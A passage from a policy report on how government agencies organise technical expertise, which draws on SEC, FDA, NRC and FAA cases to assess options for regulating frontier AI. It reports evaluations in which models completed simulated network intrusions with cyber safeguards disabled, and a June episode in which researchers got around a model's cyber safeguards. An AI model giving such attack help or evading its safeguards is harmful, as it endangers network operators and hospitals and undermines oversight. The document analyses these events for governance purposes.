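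Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, thinks Nou neglects other motives for reorganizing. His *Internal Governance of Agencies* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reorganization. A "sieve" helps leaders separate useful information from noise, a "shove" pushes the agency toward the leaders' political goals, and a "show" reassures outside observers. Carpenter's main example of a shove is from 1981, when Anne Gorsuch, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, dispersed its enforcement functions among several divisions.

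The same change can look like any of the three. When the SEC dissolved FinHub, the SEC's chairman gave a sieve explanation, saying that expertise would be more useful throughout the agency. Critics would call it a shove, like the 1981 dispersal that weakened a function the new leadership disliked. That comparison is loose, because FinHub had no enforcement power to lose and the SEC went on to write crypto rules. The cut to the crypto enforcement unit looks much more like a shove, because the agency presented it as a change of priorities.

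Carpenter also suggests that senior civil servants may be better than appointees at designing changes that improve the flow of information. The NRC's 2006 split is a partial test of this idea. Career staff proposed it for practical reasons, such as how many divisions one director could supervise. The design was sensible for the workload they expected, but it failed when the applications disappeared.

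Carpenter's earlier work explains how an agency can gain independence through its reputation. His example, as Carrigan and Poole describe it, is the origin of the FDA, where expertise came before legal authority and structure. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture around 1900, gathered evidence that additives in food and medicine were harmful, built a public movement around it, and became the recognized expert. Congress responded with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which gave the department broad new powers.

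None of the eight modern offices has done anything comparable. The FDA's digital health center comes closest, because it publishes the standard list of AI devices that researchers base their studies on. FinHub's staff earned their colleagues' respect, but few people outside the SEC and the industry had heard of them, so its closure met limited resistance.

Carrigan studies agencies with competing missions. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017), the book that followed the dissertation, challenges the claim that combining regulation with other jobs led to the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and Fukushima. According to a Cato Institute review, the agencies involved were the Federal Reserve, the American offshore oil regulator and Japan's nuclear regulator.

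Fees may influence a regulator, but the direction depends on what the regulator charges for. Critics said the Minerals Management Service, the oil regulator, had become too friendly to drillers because it kept some of their fees. Carrigan and Poole point out that those fees came from leases that were not yet producing, so the agency would have collected more money by refusing permission to produce. The same caution applies to the FDA, the NRC and New York's AI office, which all charge the firms they oversee.

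*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) examined a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programs performed worse. The main reason seems to be that their programs often require staff to take conflicting attitudes toward the same people.

FinHub had this difficulty because it both met with firms and advised colleagues on investigations. Separating the two roles would have made firms more willing to talk but left the investigators with less expertise. Carrigan and Poole describe the same tradeoff in general terms. Walls between divisions reduce confusion about priorities but also block the information sharing that justified combining the work.

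### Quantitative studies of structure

Researchers can measure the speed of rulemaking more easily than its quality. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills 2019) examined economically significant rules that US agencies proposed over four years. It used the range of job functions among each rule's listed agency contacts to measure how many kinds of staff were closely involved. Rules with a wider range took less time to finish, but the faster rules appeared more likely to lose when challenged in court.

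This finding can be consistent with the FAA's experience, in which more offices meant slower approvals, because joining a shared team early differs from reviewing a draft in sequence. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Organizing Agencies to Promulgate Rules* describes the sequential process at the FDA, where the office that starts a rule designs it, consults specialists such as economists, and then sends the draft through reviews elsewhere in the agency. FinHub also commented on other divisions' draft rules from outside the team. The studies suggest that a regulator with a few technical experts should put them on the drafting team from the start and be prepared to use some of the time saved to check the rule's legal basis.

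How quickly an agency finishes rules also depends on politics. Potter's *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* analyzed the timing of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Agencies hurried when the political climate was favorable and slowed down when the President or Congress was likely to object. A rule may therefore have taken years because the agency chose to wait, not because it was poorly organized. This complicates any comparison between Gensler's SEC and Atkins's, or between the FAA before and after the 2025 executive order on drones.

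Performance ratings offer a broader measure. Under President George W. Bush, examiners from the White House budget office rated almost every federal program on its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan and Poole report that when researchers compared these ratings, agencies led by political appointees scored lower than those led by career officials, apparently because many appointees had little relevant experience. The raters worked for the President, and part of each score concerned planning, so the ratings share a weakness with GAO's audits. The type of leader also cannot explain differences between the federal agencies in the tables, since political appointees lead all of them.

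Economists have had more success studying central banks, largely because inflation is a clear measure of whether a central bank is doing its job, while regulators have no equivalent measure.

None of these studies compares regulators that have a unit for a new technology with regulators that do not. The FDA could make a smaller comparison by recording when device reviewers consult its digital health center, then comparing recall rates for devices reviewed with and without the center's help. Reviewers probably ask for help with the hardest devices. The FDA would therefore have to compare devices of similar difficulty, because otherwise good advice could look harmful.

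### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases are too few to tell this many possible explanations apart. Two or three of the factors usually changed together, as they did at the SEC in 2025 and at the NRC around its merger, so comparing an agency before and after a reorganization is unreliable. Comparing it with another agency introduces differences in law, industry and risk.

All the agencies are American or British. This matters most for the conclusions about leadership, because American presidents replace agency heads far more readily than governments in many other countries do. Armstrong and colleagues searched much more widely, but they still found their 100-odd examples mainly in nine countries, partly because they looked for approaches that Britain could copy. Almost all the examples came from heavily regulated fields. They interviewed no consumers, so their good evidence is about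 benefits to firms and what regulators learned.

The eight cases also left a long paper trail. Auditors examine an agency when a legislature is worried, and journalists write about an office when it opens or closes. A regulator that trained 20 of its ordinary inspectors and avoided trouble would leave little record, though it might have done better than any of the eight. The evidence is probably biased against embedding experts in ordinary divisions, because doing so creates no separate office to audit.

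Most of the audits measure planning more than results. In a rare exception, the New York State Comptroller's staff redid the city's check of 32 companies. If GAO did the same with a sample of the FAA's waiver decisions or the FDA's device reviews, it would have far better evidence of those agencies' competence than their organization charts provide.

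## How far the lessons carry over to advanced AI

The eight cases mostly concern products that a regulator could examine one at a time, from firms that had to apply for permission. By contrast, the most capable AI models gain new abilities within months, most of the evidence about them stays inside the companies that train them, and one model can serve every sector. The people who understand these models can also earn far more in industry than in government.

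The table gives a judgment on how each difference affects the findings from the earlier cases. "Stronger" means the factor matters more for advanced AI than it did in those cases.

| Finding from the earlier cases | Fast change | Evidence inside developers | One model, every sector | Expensive experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions improve when experts take part in each case | Stronger | Unchanged | Stronger, and harder to arrange | Unchanged |
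| Offices last when the law sends them regular work | Unchanged | Weaker, unless a new law requires reports | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New laws help only where an old one blocks something | Unchanged | Weaker: new laws matter more generally | Weaker, for the same reason | Unchanged |
| Having enough experts matters more than where they sit | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker: their location matters too | Stronger |
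| Starting small and growing with demand works well | Weaker | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

None of the four differences changes the finding that new leaders can undo what their predecessors built.

### Capabilities that change within months

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which takes human professionals about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 and was the first model to beat the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the network attack, so the gains were not limited to one company.

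The institute meant its newer test, Zero Energy, to be much harder. Experts spent five months building the network with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, and left no deliberate way in, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in little more than five hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

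These results exaggerate the immediate danger. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, also found a sharp rise on different tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

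This pace makes the FDA's change control plans a poor template for frontier AI, because a developer cannot list in advance everything its next model will be able to do, and even the institute's specialists misjudged how long their test would last.

Growing with demand, as the FCA did over several years, also looks too slow. But a regulator of frontier AI is less likely to repeat the NRC's mistake of hiring hundreds of people for applications that disappeared, because only a few companies train these models. The work will grow mainly because each model is harder to assess than the last.

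### Evidence that stays inside the developers

The danger from a public model depends partly on how well its safeguards work, and most of the evidence on that comes from the developer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures may well be accurate, but a regulator could not check them without access to both the tests and the model.

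Regulators see even less of models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run versions without the usual refusals for their own research, and may let them change code or launch training runs. These models have no customers or outside researchers to report flaws. By contrast, the NRC has inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies send the FDA their trial plans before testing begins. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to know what to investigate, and only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

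New laws made less difference in most of the earlier cases because existing law already gave regulators the evidence they needed. The closest precedent for internal AI models is New York City's law on hiring software, under which the city seldom learned who was using the tools. Without a law requiring developers to report on their internal models, regulators may know of very little to oversee, though such a law would not guarantee competent oversight.

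### One model in every sector

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulating only the uses of AI is not enough. In the paper's example, criminals use an AI agent to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Existing law would let the police pursue each one, but the company whose model made them possible might face no consequences. Fixing the model once would be more efficient, but no one is responsible for that in a system of sector regulators.

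Sector regulators' knowledge is still valuable because a model can behave differently in each setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. A test at Anthropic would not have predicted that. The stakes were trivial, but the same problem could arise at a bank or hospital.

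Experts therefore have to reach decision-makers in many agencies at once. The FAA could not reliably coordinate three of its own divisions on drones, so coordinating a dozen separate regulators will probably be harder.

### The price of experts

The fastest attack on Zero Energy cost about $50 in computing, but experts needed five months to build the network. Skilled people are therefore scarcer than computing power for this kind of testing, and Ball notes that fixed pay scales and slow hiring make it hard for governments to recruit them. Ball adds that, by most accounts, the British and American AI institutes had still hired capable experts by 2025.

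Low pay makes it harder to recruit experts, but not impossible. Early access to unreleased models may help attract them, which would favor a central team over posts scattered across ordinary agencies. Keeping experts may be harder than hiring them, since the FDA and the NRC both lost people to the companies they regulate.

### A model that helps with cyberattacks

The United States faced this problem in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that limited its help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to a company statement published by MLex (2026), the government learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around these safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers raised the concerns that prompted the government's response.

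On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before sharing Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 with any foreign national anywhere. The bureau relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of these powers on an AI model. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response. It described the flaw as narrow and said it had received no detailed written justification. The department lifted the order on June 30.

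The department acted quickly, but its power was poorly suited to the problem. An export license restricts who can use a model by nationality, so it does nothing to stop an American from using the same flaw to attack a hospital. The order also set no public standard for Anthropic to meet.

In the European Union, the main authority would be the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office might still learn of the flaw late. Developers must report serious incidents, but a flaw nobody has exploited may not count as one. They must also reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note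 that developers decide which changes are material.

Britain would be well placed to discover the problem, since the AI Security Institute has already tested models for this ability. However, the institute is a research organization with no power to stop a release. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their defenses (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice is useful to potential victims but places no obligation on the developer. A clause that ministers proposed in October could change this by letting the government inspect AI companies.

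| | How the government learns about a public model | How it learns about a model used only internally | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside researchers, or the developer | Risk summaries and incident reports under California law, and under New York's from January 2027 | The Commerce Department, through export licenses |
| European Union | The developer's model report and incident reports | A general safety framework and incident reports | The AI Office, most clearly once a model is on the EU market |
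| United Kingdom | Tests by the AI Security Institute | Tests, if the developer offers the model | No regulator has a general power over models |

### Where to put the responsibility

Most governments have started with the agencies they already have, and Britain adopted this approach as policy. The White House proposed a framework in 2026 that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Existing agencies know their industries and can begin at once, so they are a good choice for overseeing uses of AI. They are a poor choice for overseeing frontier models because none of them is responsible for the model itself. Agencies may stretch their powers when they need to, as the Commerce Department did in June, but the power it stretched did not fit the problem, so that episode is a weak defense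 of relying on existing agencies.

Another option is a testing body without enforcement powers, such as the AI Security Institute or the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for a US-led standards body to test advanced models for national security threats before release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). The main risk is that such a body could be easy to ignore and close, as FinHub was.

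The best reply is that a testing body gets access more easily if it has no power. The institute probably could not have tested OpenAI's models with safeguards disabled without the company's cooperation, and Ball thinks companies will share sensitive information only with a body they trust not to use it against them. This argument works only if another agency can act on the results. The US Commerce Department has both parts of such an arrangement, the testing center and the export bureau. But Cyber Security News attributes the concerns behind the June order to Amazon and the National Security Agency, not to the center.

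The EU gave real powers over models to the AI Office, which sits inside its existing executive. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the office shares enforcement with national authorities, and that when one company builds an AI agent on another's model, it can be unclear who is in charge. They also doubt that governments are providing enough money and technical expertise. The EU can answer that the AI Office still has one clear job, overseeing the few companies that train the largest models, and that the Act protects that job from a change of leaders. This answer is persuasive for general-purpose models, but the objection remains strong for agents, where a regulator may lose weeks establishing who should act.

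A new regulator would avoid some of this confusion. According to PYMNTS, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that the White House was reviewing a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that inspects brokers and writes rules for them. The plan was meant to appeal to Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and to technology companies that found the government's decisions inconsistent. Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

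Ball argues that a central regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and teachers, because each has a reason to slow the technology down. Ball also expects Congress to underfund the regulator, as it had underfunded the Bureau of Industry and Security, which later issued the June order. Supporters could reply that a regulator limited to catastrophic risks at a few companies could do little for those professions, and that fees could fund it, as they do at the NRC. The reply is convincing only if the statute sets those limits, because an agency that can act on any use of AI would soon face pressure to use that power.

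The last option is private auditors. On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

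Ball makes a more developed case for private oversight. The government would authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers that opted in. Developers would have a reason to join because certification would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could hire staff and adopt new technology faster than an agency could.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and doubts about the independence of New York City's bias auditors showed that this risk is real. Ball proposes that government authorize and oversee the private bodies, with safeguards to keep them from competing by lowering their standards. That is a reasonable answer, but the September accord includes no such licensing. The government could adopt the idea by approving the auditors and requiring them to send their findings to the Center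 for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also give the center regular work.
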